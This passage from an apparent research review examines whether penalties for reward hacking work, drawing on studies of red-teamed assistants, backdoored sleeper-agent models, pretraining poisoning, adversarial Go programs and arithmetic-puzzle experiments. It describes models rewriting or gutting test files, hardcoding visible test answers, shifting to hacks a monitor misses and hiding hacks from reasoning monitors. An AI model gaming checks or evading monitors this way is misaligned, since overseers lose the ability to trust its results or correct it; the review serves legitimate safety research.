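The trend also does not account for attackers' motives. Gleave argued in his talk that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance between attackers and defenders changes little with size. He still recommended adversarial training to frontier developers as an improvement that takes few resources and that they might be neglecting.

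### What this means for patching reward hacks

For a developer who penalizes reward hacks, the transfer results suggest that, besides the policy's size, it matters how much a new exploit differs from those the policy has already been penalized for and how strong those earlier exploits were.

In the arithmetic puzzle, the policy can rewrite the test file. If the monitor flags any test that always passes, a nearby exploit would be the same trick written in a slightly different way that the monitor misses. Large classifiers coped with junk text that had moved a little, which gives some reason to hope that a large policy would give up this variant along with the original. A distant exploit would be to leave the test alone and swap the puzzle for an easier one. The closest precedent for that is the attack at the front of the prompt, which no size of model reliably withstood.

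It is hard to judge from the outside how far a new attack is from the ones a model was trained on. A person would see junk text at the start of an email and junk text at the end as the same trick, and could defeat both by ignoring nonsense, but the classifiers evidently learned something narrower. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that distance also matters for a different defence, in which models that answer questions about images do more computation before they reply. A model with only light adversarial training gained little from the extra computation when attackers could alter the image heavily, but gained notably when they could change each pixel value by no more than 16 steps out of 255. The paper attributes the difference to how near the attacked images are to the training data, though a smaller change is also a weaker attack. Developers have no similar scale for measuring the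 distance between reward hacks. Two hacks that look alike to a developer may be far apart for the policy, and the only way to find out is to penalize one, leave the other unpenalized, and count how often the unpenalized hack occurs.

The strength of the training exploits depends on what the monitor catches. If it catches only crude hacks, the penalties resemble training on RandomToken, which helped small models most and left large ones about as exposed to GCG as before. A larger policy may have an advantage over a larger classifier because it produces its own exploits, and a more capable policy may produce stronger ones to train on. The classifiers were trained only on attacks that researchers had chosen. But this advantage depends on the monitor catching the stronger exploits, which it is probably most likely to miss.

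A low success rate is also less reassuring in reinforcement learning, because an unflagged hack in 2% of a policy's outputs can become more common as training continues. By contrast, an attack that works on 2% of emails will keep working on about 2% unless somebody improves it.

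## Three earlier tests: red-teamed assistants, backdoored models and patched Go programs

FAR.AI's adversarially trained models were classifiers, and nobody had taught them to misbehave. Three older studies, from 2022 to 2024, come closer to reward hacking. They tested chat assistants that learn from an imperfect judge, language models with a planted fault, and a Go program trained by reinforcement learning. Their models are now several generations old, and work from 2025 and 2026 has changed what the studies imply for larger policies.

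### Red-teamed assistants

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's AI assistants. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which assistant they were talking to. The assistants had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four kinds. Two kinds used a judge, a separate model trained on workers' choices of the more harmful of two replies.

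Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and the judge scored the assistant's replies for harmlessness as a second measure of success.

| Kind of assistant | How it works | Workers' ratings as size grows | Judge's score as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one example conversation in its prompt | No clear trend | Flat |
| Prompted | The same with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior | No clear trend | Flat |
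| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and the judge picks out the least harmful | No clear trend | Flat |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewards the prompted model for replies that the judge scores well | No clear trend | Larger models are harder to attack |

By the judge's score, size helped only the assistants that had been trained with reinforcement learning to avoid harmful replies. This supports the idea that corrective training works better in larger models, and these RLHF assistants are also the most like a policy under a hack penalty. But they had been trained to raise that same score. Ratings from the workers who attacked the assistants are closer to a true reward, and they show no clear improvement with size.

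The workers' ratings could also have hidden a real improvement, because people disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with the original ratings and each other was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Three model sizes give only weak evidence of a trend. Three unrelated scores would improve steadily with size one time in six, so with four kinds of assistant there is about a 52% chance that at least one would do so by luck. Ganguli and colleagues collected over a thousand attacks on each assistant, which makes each score fairly precise but does not show how much it would change if Anthropic trained the same assistant again. Howe and colleagues later found that differences between training runs can outweigh the effect of doubling model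 size. The judge also grew with the assistant, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, so the improvement may come as much from a better judge as from a larger policy.

The attackers' skill, however, stayed roughly the same. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the skill of both sides by using language models as attackers. It tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and measured each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker, and for most targets the gap between the two scores predicted the odds of success well.

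A more capable assistant is therefore safer against an attacker of fixed skill, but not necessarily against one that improves at the same pace. Training also matters, since four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to attack than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model against stronger attackers for longer.

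If the same pattern held between a policy and its monitor, enlarging only the policy would make undetected hacks more common, and enlarging both would leave them about as common as before. The comparison is loose, though, because these attackers tried to persuade a model within a limited number of attempts, rather than training against it as a policy does against its monitor.

### Backdoored models

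Red teams and judges can correct only the failures that come up. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so it may never come up in ordinary testing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, then applied the standard safety training methods. These included adversarial training, in which a program generated inputs that made the model misbehave and the training penalized the misbehavior. A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, summarizes the original study as finding that none of the methods removed the triggered behavior.

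This kind of adversarial training is close to a penalty for reward hacking. It can fail if the search never produces the trigger, because the triggered behavior doesn't appear in training and no penalty acts on it directly. The rate of misbehavior measured in training can then be low even though the backdoor is intact.

The effect of model size is less certain than the survival of the backdoors. The original study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The replication tested that kind of fine-tuning on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which repeated a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. The fine-tuning examples were either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

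| Backdoored model | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, three versions | Mostly gone in one, still there in two | Gone in all three |
| 8 billion parameters, two versions | Still there in both | Mostly gone in one, still there in the other |

The backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller models, the opposite of what the original study might lead readers to expect. The team calls this weak evidence, and other replications with small models found backdoors that were easy to remove. The outcome also depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) and on how the team prepared the data used to plant the backdoor. With only five models that differ in several such ways, the effect of size remains uncertain. The team also did not repeat the adversarial training.

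The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained a model to speak normally again. Anyone who had tested the model while it spoke like a pirate would have thought the backdoor was gone.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that scale can preserve an unwanted behavior. A planted behavior survived ordinary later training in 13% of triggered tests at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. That later training did not target the behavior, so the result is not direct evidence about penalties. The larger models may also have learned the behavior more thoroughly to begin with. Still, the result points to a drawback of sample efficiency, since a model that learns a defence from a few examples may also learn an unwanted behavior from a few examples and keep it.

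Developers do much better when they know the trigger. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on exam questions by following hints that pointed to wrong answers. They then tried to train the cheating away using questions with such hints. Their exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model answers correctly without the hint but chooses the hinted wrong answer with it.

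| Method | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B after retraining on 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 70.3% | |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 3.9% | 5.9% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 for the right answer and −1 for the hinted one | 74.8% | 6.6% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 2.0% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the researchers' own version of reinforcement learning, starts some answers partway through a recorded cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. In both models, it reduced cheating to below the rate before the habit was planted, which was 20% for Qwen and 26% for GPT-OSS.

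The plain reinforcement-learning method, which amounts to a penalty with perfect detection, worked on the 20-billion-parameter model but failed on the 4-billion one. It probably failed because its group-relative update compares four sampled answers to each question. If all four follow the hint, all four earn −1 and the update has nothing to reinforce. One round of fine-tuning on correct answers beforehand gave the smaller model enough honest answers to compare. Its exploit rate fell to 1.3%, but it lost some accuracy on questions without hints.

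The two models come from different developers and differ in much besides size, so this comparison doesn't establish that a penalty works better in a larger policy. A large policy that hacked in nearly every output could run into the same problem, so the share of honest attempts at the start may matter more than the number of parameters.

The cheating also came back easily. After training on 2,000 examples of the original bad data, GPT-OSS had an exploit rate between 22% and 36%, depending on the method. Training instead on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples still roughly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 12.4% for plain reinforcement learning and from 2.0% to 4.1% for PEARL. Real reward hacking may be harder to remove because a hack that isn't flagged still earns a reward, while following the hint never did when the researchers were training the cheating away.

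### Patched Go programs

Go provides the closest early case of developers patching exploits in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Its reward was the result of each game, which, unlike a monitor's verdict, is never mistaken. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by provoking a particular kind of blunder, but it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

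This was the team's second exploit. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team added a fixed rule that blocked that exploit, and the earlier adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary, trained the same way against the patched program, found a quite different weakness and won all 1,048 games that the program played without looking ahead.

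KataGo's developers responded to the second exploit with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the exploit was under way. That was enough to stop the adversary from winning any of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched versions, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different form of the same exploit.

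In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would work. They examined later versions of KataGo that had received more of the same adversarial training. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve, and built a program that used a vision transformer in case KataGo's original type of neural network was the cause of the weakness. The table gives the adversaries' win rates. Visits measure how much a program searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

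| Defence | Original adversary, before | Original adversary, after | Newly trained adversaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that show the exploit | 97% | 0% | 91% at 512 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% | A few percent | 91% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| A different network design | No earlier version | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence worked against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them all. The adversaries that beat the two adversarially trained programs took about 5% to 26% as much computation as the programs themselves. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that a large enough collection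 of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

Most of the new exploits were variations on the old one. The differences are slight to a human player, and the same simple reply defeats them all, but the programs did not generalize from one variation to the next. This weakens the hope, drawn from the spam filters, that penalizing a hack will also stop a policy from using near copies of it.

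In some ways, the Go adversary resembles a hacking policy more closely than KataGo does. It learned by reinforcement learning against a fixed, flawed opponent, much as a policy learns against a fixed monitor, and it earned its reward without playing good Go. After each patch, further training produced another way to win. A policy under a hack penalty also keeps training after the monitor has learned to flag a hack, so the win rates of newly trained adversaries are more relevant. But the policy is probably under less pressure to find exploits. The adversary could hardly win without one, whereas a policy can also earn its reward by doing the task, and a penalty makes that option more attractive.

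None of this isolates the effect of size, because the KataGo versions also differ in design and length of training. But the adversaries used much smaller networks than the programs they beat, which limits how far the results of Panfilov and colleagues apply. In those chat experiments, greater ability protected a model from weaker attackers that had not trained against it, whereas KataGo lost to a weak player that had trained almost entirely against it. A larger monitor may therefore gain less from its size than the chat experiments suggest, since the policy trains against it throughout.

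More recent work confirms that old attackers are a poor test of a new defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with six defences for reinforcement-learning policies and 432 differently tuned attackers. The attacker settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another, so a defence tested only with attackers tuned for an earlier one would look stronger than it is. Replaying old hacks against a new monitor likewise shows little about which hacks a policy will find once it trains against that monitor.

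The alternating training that failed in Go has since had more success in language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model alongside a group of defenders, using about as much computation as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent products. The attacks were mainly prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of these attacks and tested it on the stronger half, as well as on kinds of task kept out of the attack training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. In a separate exercise modelled on a public red-teaming contest, fewer than 4% of the attacking model's attacks succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3.

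Protection therefore spread to unfamiliar attacks better than it had in Go. The test was easier for the defender in one way, though, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could only try out its attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting them. The Go defences failed against adversaries trained against the finished program. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". The improvement also cannot be attributed to scale, because OpenAI had been adding attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to its training since GPT-5.2, and its models changed in many other ways over that time.

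In OpenAI's training, an attacker that trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and OpenAI had to add a variety of defenders to make it look for others. A policy penalized for reward hacking might likewise settle on a narrow class of hacks if it trains against a single monitor. Patching the monitor against that class would then reveal little about its other weaknesses until the policy began to find them later in training.

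## Penalties when every hack is detected

The Go programs kept losing to exploits that nobody had found in time to patch. Hack penalties are most likely to work when every exploit is detected. The arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues released in March 2026 can be used to test penalties under that condition, because a short program can distinguish every hack from every honest answer.

### The puzzle and the ways to cheat

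One of the puzzles gives the policy the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. To solve it honestly, the policy writes an expression such as 83 − 96/6 − 10 in the solution file and returns the test file unchanged. The test checks that the expression uses each number exactly once, contains only numbers, brackets and basic operators, and equals the target. According to the prompt, the policy earns a reward only if the test passes and the format is right. The policy has to return both files, so it can edit the test.

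The table gives an example of each of the three hack families on this puzzle. Policies in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments produced the first and last examples, and the middle one is invented. The percentages come from Ward and colleagues, who measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model used each family after supervised training, before any reinforcement learning.

| Hack family | Example | Share of outputs |
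|---|---|---|
| Replacing the test | Leave the expression blank and make the test always report success | 2.0% |
| Removing the check on the numbers | Delete the check and answer 83 − 10 − 10 − 6 | 1.6% |
| Changing the puzzle | Change the target to 175 and answer 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 | 0.8% |

The answer with the altered target gets a proxy reward of 1 because it passes the returned test. Its true reward is 0 because that reward depends on the original numbers and target. A policy that rewrites the test but also solves the puzzle has not hacked, because both rewards are 1. Ordinary training uses only the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

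### How a few hacks in the training data spread

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on worked examples from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and because the filter kept any answer that passed, about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, were hacks.

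Without these examples, six of eight models improved at the puzzle under reinforcement learning and did not learn to hack. With the examples, several of them did learn to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still hacked in almost none of their outputs at the start of reinforcement learning, but in over 96% by the end. Their true reward fell, so they had stopped solving puzzles they could solve. Llama-3.1-8B was given the same examples and hardly ever hacked.

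The examples may also have taught the models which hack to use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which started hacking without any examples from o4-mini, always changed the target. This evidence is only suggestive, since there is just one model of each kind.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in a set of 2,000 examples. Three models of about 3 billion parameters took longer to start hacking when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. The number of hacks also rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so either could explain the difference. A comparison with the larger dataset suggests that the share matters. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in less than 20% of its outputs after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but in about 80% after training on only 100 hacks among 2,000. The extra honest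 examples may have protected it, perhaps by making it better at the puzzle.

### What the penalty did

Khalifa and colleagues tested their penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from the version trained on o4-mini's examples. For comparison, they added a warning to the prompt, such as an instruction not to modify the test file. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the policy to exploit the loophole during training and dropped that instruction afterwards, hoping the policy would hack only when told to.

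| Method | Hacking | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost every output by the end | Falls during training |
| Hack penalty | Below 20% | Recovers |
| Stricter warning | Below 20%, sooner than with the penalty | Falls to zero |
| Milder warning | Below 20%, sooner than with the penalty | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Falls at first, then recovers to about 50% |

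The penalty performed best because it reduced hacking while the policy regained its ability to solve puzzles. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate might have chosen the stricter warning, under which the policy solved no puzzles. However, the policy hardly hacked when the penalty began, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty can remove well-established hacking.

With perfect detection, the penalized reward is a weighted average of the two rewards, where p is the size of the penalty:

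reward = p × true reward + (1 − p) × proxy reward

Setting p to 0 gives ordinary training on the proxy reward, and setting it to 1 gives training on the true reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses training on the true reward as a benchmark in the same environment, where 10% of the demonstrations are hacks. Its own method, which adds a reward learned from the demonstrations, nearly matched the benchmark's accuracy with very little hacking, so a good result on this puzzle doesn't require exact hack labels.

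All the penalties that Khalifa and colleagues tested were below 1, which leaves one kind of hacking profitable. The policy can try to solve the puzzle and hack only when it gets stuck. If it solves a share s of the puzzles, this strategy earns on average

s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

Under a penalty of 0.75, a policy that solves 60% of puzzles honestly and hacks the rest earns an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.60 if it never hacks and 0.25 if it always hacks. In both of the hacked answers that the paper prints in full, the policy tried several honest expressions before it cheated, which is consistent with this strategy. The reward may therefore have encouraged some of the hacking that remained under the penalty, and a penalty of 1 or more might have reduced it further.

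The policy learns by comparing answers within a group, which adds to the problem. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight answers per puzzle. Suppose all eight have the right format, but seven fail and one is a hack. The hack earns more than the group's average, so the update makes it more likely. Because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage is about 2.6 whether the penalty is 0.25 or 0.75. So on puzzles the policy cannot solve, the size of the penalty makes no difference until it reaches 1. A penalty below 1 discourages a hack only if enough of the other answers are honest solutions.

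| Penalty | Honest solutions needed among the other seven answers |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 |

So a higher solve rate helps here too, for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. Larger policies usually have higher solve rates, but if developers give a larger policy harder problems, its solve rate may be no higher than a smaller policy's.

Experiments without a penalty also suggest that models hack less when honest solutions succeed. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters rewrite the tests for programming problems. Both models first wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. They then tried honest solutions, but when these seldom worked, they went back to hacking with tests that always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, the models returned to hacking sooner.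 In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, all unmonitored runs learned to hack on the hardest set of problems, but only 60% did on the easiest.

### Hacking on other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also checked whether a penalty on the puzzle reduced hacking elsewhere. They gave the trained policies programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The policies could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether a solution had copied its answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value chosen to pass them. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the largest number that divides n and is smaller than n. The visible tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and a policy trained on the puzzle wrote a program that always returns 1. The judge was told not to count a real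 attempt with a bug as a hack.

As the penalty on the puzzle rose, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked less on both collections. Its hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 0.38 to 0.15, and its rate on LeetCodeDataset fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Each rate is a fraction of the solutions that passed the visible tests, not of all the problems.

This gives some support to the claim that corrective training gives wider protection. In the puzzle, this model hacked almost entirely by rewriting the test, whereas on the programming problems it hacked by memorizing answers. The penalty therefore reduced a kind of hack that it had probably seldom penalized directly. But training on the puzzle had also helped to cause the hacking on other tasks. A penalty that stops a policy from learning to cheat on one task will leave it with less of a habit to carry to others. Removing a hack that the policy learned elsewhere is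 harder, and the experiment does not test that.

The LeetCodeDataset figures also need some caution. In a separate evaluation of the same model after reinforcement learning without a penalty, Khalifa and colleagues report a rate of about 0.07 to 0.08 among solutions that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. That is about half the highest rate in the penalty results, 0.14. The two evaluations may not be comparable, but the gap is large compared with the fall from 0.14 to 0.03, so the HumanEval result is stronger evidence of transfer.

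### Accurate labels, but only one model size

Of all the penalty experiments, this one is the closest to adversarial training. The label of a hack in the puzzle depends on arithmetic, so it is almost as reliable as the label of a spam email with junk text added. The policy also gains nothing by switching from one family of hacks to another, whereas in Ward and colleagues' version of the puzzle it can gain by switching because the monitor has a blind spot. But the penalty can make honest solutions more likely only after the policy has found some on its own.

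The labels do not have to be perfect, provided that their errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because they follow no pattern.

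Random errors by the monitor can still make hacking more rewarding than honest attempts. In that environment, the policy solved about 35% of its problems at the point when hacking usually began. At that solve rate, Wong and colleagues calculate that under a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average reward is about 1.25 for an honest attempt and 0.8 for a hack. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.65 for an honest attempt and 1.4 for a hack. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 83%. This break-even accuracy would be lower for a policy that solved more problems.

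Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Wong and colleagues used a single 4-billion-parameter model on a different task, so these results don't establish how a penalty's effect changes with model size. The puzzle experiment shows that a penalty with near-perfect detection can work at 7 billion parameters. It provides no evidence on whether a larger model would need fewer flagged hacks, end with a lower hacking rate, or carry more of the protection over to other tasks.

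A natural next step would be to repeat the penalty experiment on all eight of Khalifa and colleagues' models, with some changes. They trained all the parameters of their 3-to-4-billion-parameter models, but for the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models they used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the training method instead of size. Some of the models also hack so rarely that a penalty would have almost nothing to correct. A fair comparison would use one training method throughout and start every model with similar rates of hacking and honest success.

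## Penalties when the monitor misses some hacks

Real monitors usually miss some hacks, so Ward and colleagues used a monitor in the arithmetic puzzle that flags only tests rewritten to always pass. A penalty eliminated these hacks in Qwen3-8B, but the model learned to hack in a way the monitor didn't flag.

### From the flagged family to an unflagged one

The policy was first trained on o4-mini's examples, including hacks, and at that point cheated in 4.7% of its outputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it rewrote the test in most of its outputs. Ward and colleagues found that under the penalty, it never rewrote the test but deleted the check on the numbers in about 26% of its outputs. They tried several penalty sizes and got similar results.

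They do not explain why the policy chose this family or why the rate was near 26%. The policy may have chosen it because deleting the check was already the most common unflagged hack at the start. The rate may have stayed well below 100% because an honest solution also earns the full reward, so deleting the check increases the reward only on puzzles the policy would otherwise fail.

To show which model a developer relying on this monitor would choose, Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by proxy reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks, both of which a developer can measure. Among the models not trained with their own method, the top-ranked one was trained with a penalty and hacked in 28% of its outputs.

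They also gave the trained policies LeetCode programming problems in a similar format, with a test file that the policy could edit. The table shows the share of outputs that were hacks.

| Policy | Made the test always pass | Wrote the visible test's answers into the program | All hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the puzzle without a penalty | 19.2% | 31.2% | 62.9% |
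| Trained on the puzzle with the penalty | 0.4% | 28.8% | 39.3% |

The penalty's effect on the flagged family carried over almost completely to the new task. But the penalized policy copied the visible answers about three times as often as the starting model did, and nearly as often as the unpenalized policy. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor caught every hack, the penalty had reduced this kind of copying on other tasks. The comparison suggests that a penalty protects much more widely when it covers all the hacks that earn reward in training than when it covers only one family. The evidence is thin because the 28.8% is an average over three runs, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

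### Why a larger penalty does not help

A simpler experiment from the same paper makes the cause easier to see. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, to answer short questions about household objects. A correct answer earned 1. On questions about colour, the reward was deliberately flawed so that the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each added 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". The penalty in this task was 10.

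| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward for the answer | Bonus | Flagged | Total after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

Without a penalty, the policy often used both "indeed" and "actually". With the penalty, it consistently used "indeed", which gives the highest total in the table.

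The general rule follows from comparing average rewards. Let g be the extra reward that a hack earns over an honest attempt at the same task. The penalty again lowers the hack's average reward by qp, the chance of a flag times the penalty, so the hack pays when

g > qp

The condition in the opening section was a special case, with g equal to 1 − s for a policy that solves a share s of its puzzles. Rearranging the inequality shows that the smallest penalty that removes the incentive is g/q. For a bonus of 0.1, that penalty is 0.1 if the monitor always flags the word, 1 if it flags the word 10% of the time, and 10 if it flags the word 1% of the time. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough. This reasoning implies that a severe penalty can make up for rare inspections, and Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that economists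 have long applied it to crime.

That holds only if every kind of hack has some chance of detection. Before reinforcement learning, the puzzle monitor could catch hacks accounting for 2.0 of the 4.7 percentage points of hacking, or about 43%. A developer who put q = 0.43 into the formula would conclude that a penalty of 2.4 removes the incentive to hack, even on puzzles the policy can never solve. The average is misleading because q is 1 for one family of hacks and 0 for the others. The share caught also fell to zero by the end of training, although neither the monitor nor the penalty had changed.

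Comparing outputs within a group pushes the policy harder towards the monitor's blind spot. Suppose a group contains four answers about the banana, all giving the right colour. Two are plain, one uses "actually" and one uses "indeed". The standard advantage formula gives the values in the first two rows below. The last row shows a later group, after the policy has stopped using "actually".

| Group of four answers | "Actually" | "Indeed" | Each plain answer |
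|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty of 2 | −1.73 | +0.66 | +0.54 |
| With a penalty of 10 | −1.73 | +0.59 | +0.57 |
| One "indeed", three plain, any penalty | | +1.73 | −0.58 |

At first, training favours the plain answer almost as much as the one with "indeed", since both score far better than the flagged answer. Once the flagged answers are gone, the penalty no longer enters the calculation. The formula then divides by a very small standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.1 pushes the policy as strongly as a bonus of 1 would. A developer who stopped training early might see a policy that had given up the flagged hack but had not yet learned to add "indeed".

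### How the incentive changes as the policy learns

The inequality describes a policy choosing among hacks with fixed chances of detection. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, uses a similar comparison to ask what lessons training reinforces in agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more reward on average, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what the developers intended.

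In the arithmetic puzzle, a policy that loses reward for rewriting the test could learn to solve puzzles honestly or just to stop making that edit. Either change avoids the penalty, but a policy that has only stopped making the edit can still earn reward by deleting the number check. The monitor doesn't flag that deletion, so the penalties give the policy no evidence that the developers object to it too.

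Baum also argues that further training can make an agent better at evading its monitor, so that safety falls as training continues. In the inequality, the policy's own learning lowers q. Suppose a hack gains 0.6 and the penalty is 1.5. At a 50% chance of detection, the average deduction is 0.75, which is more than the hack gains. If the policy finds a version that the monitor catches only 30% of the time, the average deduction falls to 0.45, which is less than the gain. Improving the monitor raises q for a time, but Baum expects this to lead to a contest between monitor and agent in which developers might be unable to tolerate even one loss.

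According to Baum, the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning. One likely reason is that the update makes the whole output more probable. If a policy produces an argument that a rule does not apply, then breaks the rule and earns reward, the update reinforces both the argument and the violation. Baker and colleagues reported related evidence from OpenAI in March 2025. An agent trained against a monitor of its written reasoning kept hacking, but its reasoning stopped revealing the hacks.

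Hiding a hack may also reduce the reward it earns, for example if the disguised version fails more often. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) includes this loss in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In that model, a penalty replaces open hacks with hidden ones when hiding reduces the reward by less than the penalty it avoids and hidden hacks earn more than honest work.

Suppose an honest success and an open hack each earn 1 before any penalty, and concealing a hack reduces its reward to 0.6. The monitor catches every open hack but no concealed ones. With a penalty of 0.25, an open hack earns 0.75 and remains the best choice whether honest attempts succeed 30% or 70% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, an open hack earns only 0.5, less than a concealed one. A policy that would succeed 70% of the time now does best by working honestly, but one that would succeed 30% of the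 time does best by concealing its hack. Raising the penalty further changes neither choice.

Hochberg's model therefore gives another reason why a higher solve rate helps a penalty work. He also proposes rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved. In the example, a reward of 0.65 would make such a report more rewarding than the concealed hack. The difficulty is checking the reports, because a policy with a 30% chance of success would also gain by reporting that a solvable task is impossible.

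Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. They argue that training penalizes neither a policy that always follows a rule nor one that follows it only where a violation would be noticed. If a task can be completed only by an unnoticed violation, the second policy gets more reward. They conclude that no test of behavior can show that a model complies when nobody is watching, because the test itself involves watching the model.

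This argument concerns what training rewards, and not every trained model may follow that incentive. A policy might still generalize from the penalized hacks to others, as larger classifiers did when the junk text moved only a little. Researchers can measure whether this happens when the true reward is known, and in the arithmetic puzzle it mostly did not.

### How often penalties fail this way

Ward and colleagues' results do not show how common this failure is, because they chose tasks and monitors that produced it. In the small tasks, they adjusted the conditions until ordinary training led to the flagged hack and a penalty failed to suppress the unflagged one. Their monitors were also simple rules. A language model acting as judge would have less clear-cut blind spots, which might be harder for a policy to find.

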